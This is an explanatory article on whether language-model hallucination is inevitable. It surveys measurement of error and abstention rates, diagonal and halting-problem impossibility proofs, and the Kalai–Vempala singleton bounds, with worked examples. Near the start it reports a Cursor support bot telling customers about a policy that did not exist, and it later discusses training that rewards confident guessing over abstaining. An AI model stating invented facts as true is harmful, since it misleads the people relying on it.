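# Is hallucination in language models inevitable, or a result of how they are trained?

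## What the dispute is about and how hallucination is counted

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes text by repeatedly picking a likely next piece of it. When a model writes a plausible false statement and presents it as true, this is usually called hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to reply only if it knew. Over three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

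People who study or sell language models disagree about what causes hallucination and whether anyone can eliminate it. The New York Times' *A.I. Is Getting More Powerful, but Its Hallucinations Are Getting Worse* (May 2025) presented the main claims together. It opened with a support bot at Cursor, a tool for programmers, that told customers they could no longer use the software on more than one computer. Cursor had no such policy, and some customers had cancelled their accounts before the company could tell them so. More significantly, the article reported that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, then its newest models, had done worse than the older o1 on the company's own tests of factual accuracy.

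Amr Awadallah, chief executive of Vectara, a firm that builds AI tools for businesses, told the paper, "Despite our best efforts, they will always hallucinate." The article's explanation was that these systems guess the most probable response instead of following rules that engineers wrote, so they make some mistakes. Laura Perez-Beltrachini, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh, pointed to training, saying that systems that focus on one task "start forgetting about others". OpenAI spokeswoman Gaby Raila replied that hallucinations "are not inherently more prevalent in reasoning models" and that the company was working to reduce the higher rates.

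These three statements conflict less than the news article makes it seem, because Awadallah was talking about every model that will ever exist, Perez-Beltrachini about a side effect of training, and Raila about whether one type of model is inherently worse. OpenAI made a bolder claim that September. Its *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper by Kalai and colleagues (three of the four authors worked at OpenAI), lists the inevitability of hallucination among common misconceptions, on the grounds that "language models can abstain when uncertain". This contradicts Awadallah's statement, or at least one reading of it.

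### How a language model is made

Training starts with pretraining. Engineers run a very large collection of text through the model and adjust it, over and over, so that it gives a higher probability to whatever piece of text really comes next. The pieces, called tokens, are mostly words or fragments of words. The probability of a whole passage is then the product of the probabilities of its pieces, each one taken in the light of the pieces before it:

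p(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

Pretraining does not label sentences as true or false. As OpenAI points out, the model is given only examples of fluent language and has to approximate their overall distribution. Spelling and matching brackets follow regular patterns, so a large model seldom gets them wrong, but a pet's birthday can't be predicted from any pattern. Pretraining produces a base model, which is good at continuing a text but has not been specifically trained to answer questions.

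All later training is called post-training. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller set of example questions and answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a person or a program scores them, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI used large-scale reinforcement learning to build o3 and o4-mini, which are reasoning models, meaning they write out intermediate steps before they answer. According to The New York Times, companies had come to rely on reinforcement learning because they had used up nearly all the English text on the internet.

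Perez-Beltrachini's remark is about what happens when a model is trained on something new. The model can lose earlier abilities or knowledge, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. If that is the cause of an error, the model once had the fact and lost it. In the birthday example, the model may never have had the fact. A model might also lack the fact, have some internal sign of lacking it, and guess anyway because its training rewarded guesses. Any of these could produce the same wrong date, and a remedy for one may not fix the others.

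### Calibration and abstention

A model is calibrated when the probabilities it gives to statements match how often they are true. Kalai and colleagues borrow a comparison with weather forecasting, where it rains on about 70% of the days for which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. A model can be calibrated without knowing much. A forecaster who gave the long-run average chance of rain every morning would be calibrated but nearly useless. Likewise, a calibrated model with no information about Kalai's birthday would spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. If it had to give one date, it would be wrong 364 times in 365, and its answer would not show its uncertainty. Base models are often calibrated. Their paper reprints charts for OpenAI's GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the probabilities match the results well before reinforcement learning and less well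 after it.

Abstention is a reply that declines to give an answer, such as "I don't know". It is the simplest way for a model to show uncertainty. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, allowed for it in SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions with one indisputable answer each. A grader marks every reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The ideal model answers as many questions correctly as it can and abstains when it is not confident.

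Under the grading instructions in *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a later version of the test, a hedged reply counts as an attempt if it settles on an answer. One example in the instructions asks for the names of Barack Obama's children. A reply that gives both names with a note that they need double-checking is marked correct, while a reply that lists several candidates without choosing is marked not attempted. If a hedged reply settles on a wrong answer, it counts as an error despite the expressed doubt.

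Abstaining too often also makes a model less useful. A model that declined every question would never hallucinate, but it would be useless. On *KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests the breadth and depth of a model's knowledge, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions.

### False about the world, or false to a document

A faithfulness hallucination departs from the prompt or from a document that the user supplied, while a factuality hallucination is a false statement about the world. As an example of the first, *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a chatbot's summary that says the US drug regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the source article says the regulator approved it in 2019. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) had already separated source knowledge from world knowledge,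 and *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) made factuality and faithfulness its two main categories. Other researchers sort errors into "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" along nearly the same line, and the field has not settled on one scheme.

Text can be true without being faithful to its source, as when a summary adds a correct fact that isn't in the article. If the article contains a mistake, a summary that repeats it is faithful but false.

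The Times report drew on both kinds of test. Vectara, Awadallah's company, gives a model a passage and asks for a summary that uses only the information in it. OpenAI's tests ask factual questions without supplying a passage. A bad score on one kind of test is weak evidence about the other, since copying faithfully from a page and recalling a fact from training are different tasks. Developers use this difference in retrieval-augmented generation, where they fetch relevant documents and give them to the model before it answers. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes the result as greater accuracy, "but not 100%".

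### What "inevitable" and "complexity" can mean

People use "inevitable" for at least three claims, and the claims differ a great deal in strength.

The weakest claim of inevitability is that every model gets at least one question wrong. A proof of this would not establish how often models fail. The claim would be true even if a model got only one question in a billion wrong, and a user might never see that error.

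A more practical claim, limited to base models, is that they err on ordinary questions at a rate predictable from the training data. Kalai and colleagues defend this claim for facts that follow no pattern, such as a birthday that appears in a single obituary.

Most readers will take Awadallah's next sentence in the Times, "that will never go away", to mean that any useful finished system must keep stating falsehoods, which is a stronger claim than either of the previous two. Kalai and colleagues reject this claim. Their counterexample is a program that answers from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and writes "I don't know" whenever a question is outside both. It never hallucinates, but it answers too little to be a good chatbot, so it is a weak counterexample to a claim about useful systems. The remaining dispute is over how much a system has to answer before people call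 it useful, and whether it can answer that much without stating falsehoods.

Both sides cite the same paper as evidence. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* reported it as an admission that language models "will always hallucinate". Illinois Tech's *Hallucinations are inherent to AI*, a university library guide for students, states that hallucinations are inevitable and lists the paper first in its references. This reading is partly understandable, because OpenAI concedes that accuracy will never reach 100%, since some questions can't be answered. But OpenAI's argument depends on the difference between failing to answer a question and answering it falsely.

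"Complexity" is also ambiguous. Someone who says that more complex models hallucinate more may mean larger models, with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), or models that face a wider variety of questions. A general chatbot, for example, gets a much wider variety than a program that only answers questions about one shop's refund policy. The two kinds of complexity vary independently, since a company can use a large model for a narrow job or a small model for a broad one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) also use the term "statistical complexity" in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of their paper published in *Nature*, to mean the lack of any short pattern behind a set of facts. This kind of complexity depends on what people ask about, not on the size of the model.

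OpenAI has argued both ways on whether smaller models hallucinate more. In the document released with o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) expected the smaller o4-mini to do worse because smaller models know less about the world and "tend to hallucinate more". Five months later, the company pointed out that a small model that knows no Māori can say so when asked a question in Māori, whereas a model that knows a little has to judge how likely its answer is to be right. Both arguments are reasonable, because a small model has more gaps in its knowledge but some of those gaps may be easier to notice.

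### Three error rates

Take two invented models and give each the same 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 40 |
| Wrong | 45 | 15 |
| Abstentions | 5 | 45 |
| Overall error rate: wrong ÷ all questions | 45 ÷ 100 = 45% | 15 ÷ 100 = 15% |
| Error rate among attempts: wrong ÷ (right + wrong) | 45 ÷ 95 = 47% | 15 ÷ 55 = 27% |
| Failure-to-abstain rate: wrong ÷ (wrong + abstentions) | 45 ÷ 50 = 90% | 15 ÷ 60 = 25% |

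Model A is more accurate, so it ranks higher when only right answers count, but it gives users false answers three times as often as Model B. Real models differ in the same way. On *KGHaluBench*, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each matched the reference descriptions in 38.80% of cases, but Llama hallucinated in 30.00% and Gemma in 58.67%, because Llama abstained far more often.

The overall error rate measures how often a question gets a false answer. The error rate among attempted answers is the right one to use when deciding how far to trust an answer the model has already given. The failure-to-abstain rate covers only the cases where the model does not answer correctly, and measures how often it gives a wrong answer in those cases instead of abstaining.

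Published tests use all three, and "hallucination rate" can mean any of them. Vectara counts only the articles that a model summarised, so its figure is a rate among attempts, and it separately reports how often the model produced a summary. For SimpleQA, *HalluLens* (2025) lists a "correct given attempted" score; subtracting it from 100% gives the error rate among attempts. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 expert-level questions from the firm Artificial Analysis, uses the failure-to-abstain rate, with partly correct answers added to the denominator. Grok 4 and GPT-5 both got 39% of its questions right, but by this measure Grok 4's rate was 64% and GPT-5's was 81%.

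The OpenAI percentages in the Times report were most likely the share of all questions answered wrongly. OpenAI gave no formula, but o4-mini's 20% accuracy and 79% hallucination rate on SimpleQA leave 1%, which matches the abstention rate the company later published for that model on that test.

The choice matters for an objection raised within weeks. In Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025), an interviewee who disputed the Times report said that reasoning models hallucinate more because they "take more swings at the plate". More attempts can produce both more right answers and more wrong ones. If this were the only cause, the share of all questions answered wrongly would rise much more than the share of attempts that were wrong.

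The failure-to-abstain rate can make an accurate model look bad. A model with 95 right answers, 5 wrong ones and no abstentions scores 100%, the worst possible result. A low error rate can also make a model look better than it is, because a model can avoid errors by declining to answer. The main score in *AA-Omniscience* subtracts wrong answers from right ones, and Jackson and colleagues note that a model that declined every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth among the 36 they tested.

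## Proofs that every language model must be wrong somewhere

Testing can't show that a model will never hallucinate, because nobody can try every possible question. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) defines hallucination exactly in a simplified mathematical setting and proves that no model can avoid it there.

A question in this world is any finite string of text. A function f assigns exactly one correct answer, f(s), to each question s. The function is computable, which means that some computer program can work out its value for every question. A language model is also a computable function: it takes in any string and, after a finite number of steps, returns another string. Training gives the model correct question-and-answer pairs one at a time. Write hᵢ for the model after it has seen i pairs. Xu and colleagues define the model as hallucinating with respect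 to f when

for every i, there is some question s with hᵢ(s) ≠ f(s).

So however long training lasts, the model's output differs from the correct answer on at least one question. This definition of hallucination is much broader than the usual one, because it includes implausible outputs and even correct answers in different words. A different Xu, Bowen Xu (2025), objects in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* that many sentences can express one meaning. That flaw is easy to repair. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) allow each question a set of acceptable answers and still prove the same kind of theorem.

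### The diagonal argument

The proof uses a method that Georg Cantor invented in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with a table that has a row for each model, a column for each question, and the models' answers in the cells. Here is a small version with three models and three yes-or-no questions.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
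| Model 1 | **yes** | yes | no |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | no |
| Model 3 | no | yes | **yes** |
| Truth | no | yes | no |

The bottom row reverses each answer on the diagonal. Model 1 answers "yes" to question 1, so the truth for that question is "no". Model 2 answers "no" to question 2, so the truth is "yes", and the same rule applies to Model 3 and question 3. Each model now gets one question wrong and the other two right.

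In the full proof, the table has infinitely many rows and columns. Each model takes up many rows, one for each stage of its training, so training it further only moves it to another row with its own diagonal entry. The model in row k has been trained on at most the first k correct answers, so the correct answers can be chosen one question at a time without circularity. The result covers any collection of models that a program could list one after another. According to Xu and colleagues, this includes every existing language model, because each model's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of its input length.

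One error per model would be a very weak result, so the paper extends the proof to show that every model makes infinitely many errors. The answers can now be any strings, not only "yes" and "no". The proof uses a correct answer to question 1 that differs from Model 1's answer, a correct answer to question 2 that differs from the answers of Models 1 and 2, and so on. If the first three models answer question 3 with 4, 7 and 9, the correct answer could be 5. A suitable answer always exists because each step rules out only finitely many of the infinitely many possible strings. Model 1 is then wrong on every question, Model 2 is wrong from the second question onwards, and Model 1,000 is wrong from the thousandth onwards.

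### Which truths defeat which models

The table works because the truth is chosen after looking at the models' answers. Real facts, such as a person's birthday, don't depend on what a model would answer. Xu and colleagues argue that hallucination is also inevitable in the real world because their formal world is part of it. But for any single model, they prove only that it would be wrong under some possible truth, and they note that this truth can differ from model to model.

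Although no program is right in every possible world, for every computable truth there is a program that gets it entirely right, namely the one that computes it. Xu and colleagues also prove a stronger positive result. For any set of computable truths that a program could list, a single model can learn each truth in the set without error from a finite number of examples.

Suzuki and colleagues strengthen the impossibility result by constructing a single set of correct answers for which every computable model gets infinitely many questions wrong. No program can compute these answers, because that program would itself be one of the models and would make no errors.

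Xu and colleagues also tested five models between December 2023 and May 2024, all since replaced by newer ones. One task was to list every string of a given length made from the letters a and b. The number of strings doubles with each extra letter, so a program with polynomial running time can't list them all once the strings are long enough. The two versions of GPT-4 succeeded at length six and failed at length seven, where the full list has 128 strings. The theorem doesn't explain this failure, since it concerns lengths that grow without limit, and a few lines of code can list 128 strings almost instantly. On another task, all five models failed to return the fifth character of a 256-character string. The theorem doesn't explain that failure either, since Xu and colleagues present the task as one a model can learn to do perfectly.

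### How the proof treats "I don't know"

The formal definition counts any output that differs from the correct answer as a hallucination, so abstaining is an error. For example, a model hallucinates if it outputs "I don't know" when the correct answer is "Paris". A model that declined every question would count as hallucinating on nearly all of them.

In their discussion of the theorem, however, Xu and colleagues write that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that a model may decline any number of questions before it answers one. In one experiment, they gave full credit for replying "unknown" to every question about strings that the examples had not covered. They claim that once a model that may abstain answers a question outside its training data, its answer is wrong in some possible world.

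This second claim is much weaker than the theorem because it concerns what could be false, not what is. A model that answered a few unseen questions and happened to get them all right would satisfy it. The claim also does not apply to the database program in Kalai and colleagues' counterexample, which the formal theorem covers only by counting the program's abstentions as errors.

### Size plays no part in the proof

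The argument applies to any computer program that has to answer every question. The program need not be a neural network, have a minimum number of parameters or be trained on flawed data. Even a three-line program that answers "yes" to everything has a row in the table, as a chatbot does, and the same reversal makes it wrong on at least one question.

For that reason, the proof can't support the claim that models hallucinate because they are complex. It applies equally to OpenAI's o1 and o3, so it can't explain why o3 did worse on the company's tests. Xu and colleagues expect size to help in some cases. They write that more parameters let a model capture more complicated truths, and that adding layers might eliminate errors on questions that a program can answer in polynomial time. Extra layers can't enable it to answer questions that need exponential time. "Complexity" here means the amount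 of computation a question requires.

They also say that their theorem about single models does not apply to models that get outside help, such as from a search engine or a database. These sources give a model information about the truth that did not come from its training pairs.

### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) restates the diagonal argument and concludes that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". That conclusion doesn't follow from an infinite number of errors, because how often users meet an error depends on how often they ask questions the model gets wrong.

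Suppose that half of all prompts are one word long, a quarter are two words long, an eighth are three words long, and so on, so that prompts of length n have probability (1/2)ⁿ. Suppose also that a model answers every prompt of up to m words correctly and every longer prompt wrongly. It makes infinitely many errors, because there are infinitely many longer prompts. But the probability that a user sends one of them is

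(1/2)ᵐ⁺¹ + (1/2)ᵐ⁺² + (1/2)ᵐ⁺³ + … = (1/2)ᵐ.

For m = 10 this is about one prompt in a thousand, and for m = 30 about one in a billion. Suzuki and colleagues use the same arithmetic, with whole numbers in place of prompts, to explain why their result is compatible with the diagonal theorem. They define a model's hallucination probability as the chance that it gives an unacceptable answer to a randomly drawn question, and prove that a suitable training method can bring this probability arbitrarily close to zero.

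The proof assumes that the training questions are independent draws from the same distribution as users' questions, and that every training answer is acceptable. Suzuki and colleagues call the second assumption strong, and say that it would essentially be enough for the most frequent answer to each question to be acceptable. The proof also requires enough data. To know in advance how much is enough, developers need some guarantee about question length, for instance that at least 99% of questions have fewer than 200 characters, with similar guarantees for percentages closer to 100. Without such a guarantee, some amount of data is still enough for any given distribution of questions, but nobody can specify that amount beforehand.

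Their proof uses a deliberately crude program that memorises every training pair. If a question matches a stored one, the program returns the stored answer. Otherwise it returns an empty reply, which counts as an error unless the question allows it. They choose a length that few questions exceed, then collect enough data to contain nearly all the shorter questions people are likely to ask. The chance of error is at most the chance of a long question plus the chance of a short one that the program hasn't stored, and both can be made as small as required with enough data.

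The amount of data can be enormous. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27²⁰, or about 4 × 10²⁸, strings of twenty characters. In the worst case they are all equally likely, and the program has to store most of them. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that no method can avoid this exponential growth in every case. Real models must therefore exploit regularities in language, which the theorem does not assume exist.

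The result shows that the diagonal argument sets no minimum error rate, but it is not evidence that actual chatbots have low error rates. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that where hallucination is a practical problem, the cause is the data or the algorithm. Bowen Xu adds a simpler objection. Real systems accept and produce text of limited length, so the number of possible questions is finite, and with enough resources a training set could in theory contain them all.

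### The halting problem

Other proofs start from a real problem rather than a truth invented to defeat the models. The problem is to tell, from the text of a computer program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this correctly in every case.

Suppose that a program H could tell whether any program stops on a given input. We could then write another program, D, that takes in the text of any program P and uses H to check whether P would stop when given its own text. D runs forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts. H is wrong about D, so H can't exist. This is the diagonal argument again, with D's behavior corresponding to the reversed answers.

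Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla, in *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This* (2024), use undecidable problems of this kind to argue that neither better architectures nor fact-checking can eliminate hallucination. According to Karpowicz's summary in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025), they reason that a model that could always detect its own hallucinations would solve the halting problem. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) argues more directly that if a language model answered every halting question correctly, a simple program built around it would be the impossible H. The model must fail on infinitely many programs, since a lookup table could correct any finite number of failures.

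The halting problem improves on the invented truth in one respect, because programmers do ask whether their code will finish. But a cautious program could run the code for an hour, report "it stops" if it stops, and otherwise reply "I don't know". It would never state a falsehood, and this is consistent with Turing's proof because the program doesn't settle every case. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* accepts that a model must "guess or refuse", but treats both as leading to hallucination. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* separates the two, and its only objection to refusing is that it "reveals incompleteness".

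The conclusion therefore depends on requiring the system to give a definite verdict on every question. The same is true of detecting hallucinations. Turing's result rules out a perfect detector that always reaches a verdict, but not a cautious one that marks some true statements as unverified.

Banerjee and colleagues also appeal to Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. Here, too, a model may be able to reply truthfully. Suzuki and colleagues give the example of the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. An acceptable answer to "Is it true?" is that the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor disprove it.

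*Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey, applies undecidability to more ordinary parts of a model's work. It argues that classifying every user's intention perfectly would require solving an undecidable problem, and that a model can't predict how many tokens it will produce. Neither limit forces a model to make a false statement about the world. A model can respond to an unclear request with a clarifying question, and it can name the capital of France without first predicting the length of its reply. Developers can also cap the length of replies, and then running the model shows whether it stops.

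### Karpowicz's theorem on pooling knowledge

Karpowicz, a researcher at Samsung's AI centre in Warsaw, asks what happens inside a model when it combines partial knowledge into one answer. He models this as an auction. The model's components, such as the attention heads that select which earlier text to use, each hold some knowledge and "bid" to influence the answer. An account charges or credits every component for its contribution. He lists four requirements for an ideal system:

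- Truthfulness: reporting its knowledge accurately is each component's best strategy, whatever the other components report.
- Conservation of information: the charges and credits add up to zero, which he interprets as a ban on creating knowledge from nothing.
- Participation: no component with relevant knowledge does worse by contributing than by staying out.
- Optimality: the system returns the best answer that the available knowledge supports.

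He proves that no system can meet all four when the components "contest" a relevant fact. This means, roughly, that they all hold the fact, so the credit for it doesn't divide cleanly between them. The word is misleading, because the components need not disagree.

A case with two components shows why. An established result in economics, the Green–Laffont theorem, fixes the form of the account once truthfulness and optimality hold. The only free parts are one adjustment per component, and a component's own report can't affect its own adjustment. Write a for the first component's adjustment, which depends on the second component's report, and b for the second component's adjustment, which depends on the first component's report. For the account to balance, a and b must add up to the total credit owed. Suppose that this is 1 if at least one component reveals the shared fact and 0 if neither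 does. Using 1 for "reveals" and 0 for "withholds":

- neither reveals: a(0) + b(0) = 0
- only the first reveals: a(0) + b(1) = 1
- only the second reveals: a(1) + b(0) = 1

Adding the last two lines and subtracting the first gives a(1) + b(1) = 2. But when both components reveal the fact, the total credit should still be 1, which is a contradiction. If they held two different facts worth 1 each, the total would be 2 and there would be no contradiction. With three or more components, the contradiction arises only if all of them, not just pairs, share a fact.

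The theorem's conclusion depends on the requirement of a balanced account. Without it, a system can be truthful and give the best available answer. Karpowicz does not claim that the theorem covers every model or every question, or that the output must be false, and he notes that the proof never uses the participation requirement. If honesty has to be the best policy only on average, and not against every possible set of reports, the account can balance again. The impossibility also disappears if a single available response can express all the relevant truth.

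Karpowicz's opening example shows that his result is far from a proof that models must state falsehoods. A user asks how trade talks ended, and the model has information that the talks took place but not about their outcome. It could reply with exactly that. Karpowicz objects that users may find this reply unsatisfying, but he doesn't claim that it contains anything false.

Karpowicz has two further theorems, one about combining probability forecasts and one about transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In both, the imbalance appears as confidence in the combined answer beyond what the parts supplied. But its size in a transformer depends on how an analyst divides the network into parts. Dividing the network differently changes the imbalance but not the model's output, so the imbalance alone can't show that an answer is false. Karpowicz makes this point himself and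 leaves testing his theory on real models to later work.

### The open-world argument

Bowen Xu bases his case for inevitability on an old philosophical point, that past experience can't guarantee anything about the future. In Bertrand Russell's example, a turkey that is fed at the same time every day concludes that it always will be, but one day the farmer kills it instead. Xu argues that an intelligent system faces the same difficulty, because it must deal with unlimited time and space and with tasks that nobody specified when building it. He calls this the open-world assumption.

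Xu separates two kinds of hallucination. In false memorisation, the model contradicts a fact in its own training data. Developers can in principle correct this, since the data are finite. In false generalisation, the model extends what it has learned to a new case and gets it wrong. He considers this kind inevitable because of the "no free lunch" theorem of machine learning, according to which no learning method is better than the others across all possible problems. A rule that fits past data perfectly can still fail on new questions, and nothing in those data shows which rule will succeed.

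This is a direct response to Suzuki and colleagues, whose guarantee requires training questions to come from the same distribution as future ones. Xu agrees with them when that condition holds but denies that it holds in general. He also doubts that training a second model to catch hallucinations would solve the problem, since that model would also have to generalise to new cases.

However, the argument shows only that a system has no guarantee of being right, which doesn't mean it will be wrong. The no-free-lunch theorem treats all possible worlds alike, while the actual world has regularities that models can learn. Xu accepts that no agent could adapt to a completely unstable environment. His argument also gives no error rate, so even if some false generalisations are certain, they might be frequent or very rare.

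Xu concedes that "I don't know" would avoid many of the supposedly inevitable errors, but he rejects it as a general cure because it would reduce an intelligent system to a database. His example is a system that knows 1 + 1 = 2 and x × 2 = x + x. Nobody would want it to reply "I don't know" when asked for 1 × 2. But the answer follows from what the system already knows, so giving it requires no guess about the future. A system could work out such answers and still abstain when it lacks evidence.

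The argument is stronger for questions that can't be usefully answered without going beyond the record, such as whether a treatment will help a new patient. Even then, the system can give a probability, as a weather forecaster does, without saying anything false, whatever the outcome. Xu's conclusion depends on requiring definite answers to questions that the evidence does not settle.

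## Proofs that models trained to predict text get rare facts wrong

The diagonal argument applies to every computer program, but it gives no error rate and relies on a ground truth constructed to make the models wrong. Other proofs apply only to models that have learned to predict text well. They relate a model's error rate to how many facts occur exactly once in the training data, which a developer could in principle count.

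Kalai and Vempala published the original result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024). They start from a conflict between predicting text and stating truths. Their example is a sentence saying that a named woman ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. People write many such sentences, so a phone keyboard should suggest "sandwich" after "tuna". But a model that makes up new sentences of this kind will almost always write something false, because the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones. Pretraining optimises a model for prediction, and developers then use the same model to generate text.

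The proof assumes ideal conditions, in which every training document is drawn independently from an unchanging source, contains at most one fact and has no errors. It also assumes that the facts are arbitrary, so nobody could work out an unseen one from the others. This excludes arithmetic, for example, where a model can learn the rule.

### How much the training data leave out

The proof requires an estimate of how often text will mention facts that aren't in the training data. Alan Turing devised one, which I. J. Good published in 1953. A training example would be new to someone who had read all the others exactly when its fact occurs only once in the data. The share of such examples, called the singleton rate, estimates the chance that the next example will contain a new fact.

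Suppose the data contain 100 mentions of birthdays. Twenty people have one mention each, and eight people have ten each. The singleton rate is 20 ÷ 100, or 20%, so about one in five future mentions should be of a birthday that isn't in the data. The rate is only 20%, even though 20 of the 28 people appear just once, because it is a share of mentions rather than of people.

A calibrated model reproduces this proportion. It gives about 20% of its probability to statements outside its training data, but it can't tell which of them are true. If false statements far outnumber true ones, nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

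hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. They assume here that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. The factor of 300 makes the formula useless unless falsehoods outnumber facts by many thousands to one. With 364 wrong dates for every right one, that term alone is 300 ÷ 364, or 82%. The proof also covers only models that write unprompted text, and it ignores abstention.

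### From judging statements to generating them

Kalai, Vempala and colleagues removed these limits in a 2025 preprint. They compare writing text with judging whether a given text is valid. They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones, which includes "I don't know", and a set E of errors, and write |V| and |E| for the number of texts in each. In their test of judging, half of the items are valid texts, in proportion to how often they occur in real text, and the other half are errors picked at random from E, each with equal probability. A judge who accepted everything would get half of the items wrong.

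A language model can take this test without further training, because it already gives every text x a probability, written p̂(x). The rule is to accept x as valid if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, and otherwise to reject it. The cut-off, 1/|E|, is the probability that each error would have if a model spread all its probability evenly over the errors. The theorem then holds for any model, whatever its size or design:

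err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model produces an error when it generates a text.
- err_iiv is the share of test items that the model misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid texts to errors, which is tiny when there are many ways to be wrong.
- δ measures miscalibration at the cut-off. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the texts it accepts and the share of real text that they make up.

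A single birthday shows how the terms fit together. Real text always gives the right date, but the model knows nothing about it and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so it rejects every date, including the right one. The right date makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the cut-off, so δ is 0. The theorem gives

err ≥ 2 × 1/2 − 1/364 − 0 ≈ 99.7%

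and the model's true error rate, 364/365, is also about 99.7%.

Now suppose that the model always writes "I don't know" instead, which avoids errors but departs from the text it was supposed to predict. The model still rejects the right date, so err_iiv is still 1/2. But it now puts all of its probability on "I don't know", which is above the cut-off and never occurs in real answers to this question, so δ is 1. The right-hand side of the inequality is then below zero, so the theorem allows an error rate of zero.

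### Why the inequality holds

The proof treats texts above and below the cut-off separately. Above it, the model accepts every text, so its only misjudgements are the errors it accepts. All the errors share half of the test evenly, so each makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. The model gives each accepted error a probability of more than 1/|E|, over twice that share. Its chance of generating one of these errors is therefore at least twice their combined share of the test.

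Below the cut-off, the model rejects everything, so its only mistakes there are on valid texts. Valid texts make up half of the test, and real text contains no errors in this setting, so the share of real text below the cut-off is twice the share of test texts wrongly rejected. The probability the model assigns to this region differs from that share of real text by δ. Each valid text in the region gets a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they get at most |V|/|E|, and the rest goes to errors. Adding the results for the two regions gives the theorem.

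The proof does not depend on the model generating text one word at a time. Some researchers have blamed hallucination on word-by-word generation, since a model can start a sentence that it has no truthful way to finish. Kalai and Vempala reply that any probability distribution over whole documents can be written as a series of next-word probabilities. If limits on computation are ignored, generating text word by word therefore adds no errors.

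### Why pretraining tends to make δ small

Pretraining adjusts a model to reduce its loss, which is the average of −log p̂(x) over real text. The loss is high when the model gives low probabilities to what people wrote.

Suppose the texts above the cut-off make up 80% of real text, but the model gives them a total probability of only 70%. Then δ is 0.1. An easy way to reduce the loss is to multiply the probability of every text above the cut-off by some number s, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. With s at about 1.7, the model's total for these texts rises to the correct 80%.

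More generally, write T for the set of texts above the cut-off, p(T) for their share of real text and p̂(T) for the model's total. When s is 1, the slope of the loss as s changes is

p̂(T) − p(T)

and the size of this slope is exactly δ. If δ isn't zero, a small change in s reduces the loss, so training has not yet reached a minimum. The argument requires a model flexible enough to make roughly this adjustment, and training that comes close to a minimum.

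A model that gave every plausible text the same probability would also have a δ of zero. Kalai and colleagues note that an auditor could estimate δ by checking how often real texts and the model's own texts exceed the cut-off. The GPT-4 charts are only indirect evidence of a small δ because, as Kalai and Vempala note, they cover multiple-choice answers rather than statements a model generates.

### The singleton bound

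To apply the theorem to rare facts, Kalai and colleagues consider questions whose answers follow no pattern. Each question has one right answer, drawn at random from a list and independently of all the others. The training data sometimes give this answer and sometimes abstain, but they never give a wrong one. With a probability of at least 99%, any method of training then produces a model for which

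err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here err is an overall error rate, sr is the singleton rate (excluding abstentions), and N is the number of training examples. The term min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question, and the 2 above it is the number of valid replies to a question (the right answer and "I don't know"). The term with N accounts for randomness in which facts end up in the training data.

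For birthdays, let the singleton rate be 0.2, with 364 wrong dates and a δ of zero. With 100 million training examples, the natural logarithm of N is about 18.4, so

err ≥ 0.2 − 2/364 − (35 + 6 × 18.4)/10,000 ≈ 0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 ≈ 0.18

The base model must get about 18% of the questions wrong. Kalai and colleagues summarise the same example as "at least 20%", which leaves out the small subtractions. With less data the subtractions are no longer small:

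| Training examples | Allowance for chance | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3% | none (the result is negative) |
| 1 million | 11.8% | 7.7% |
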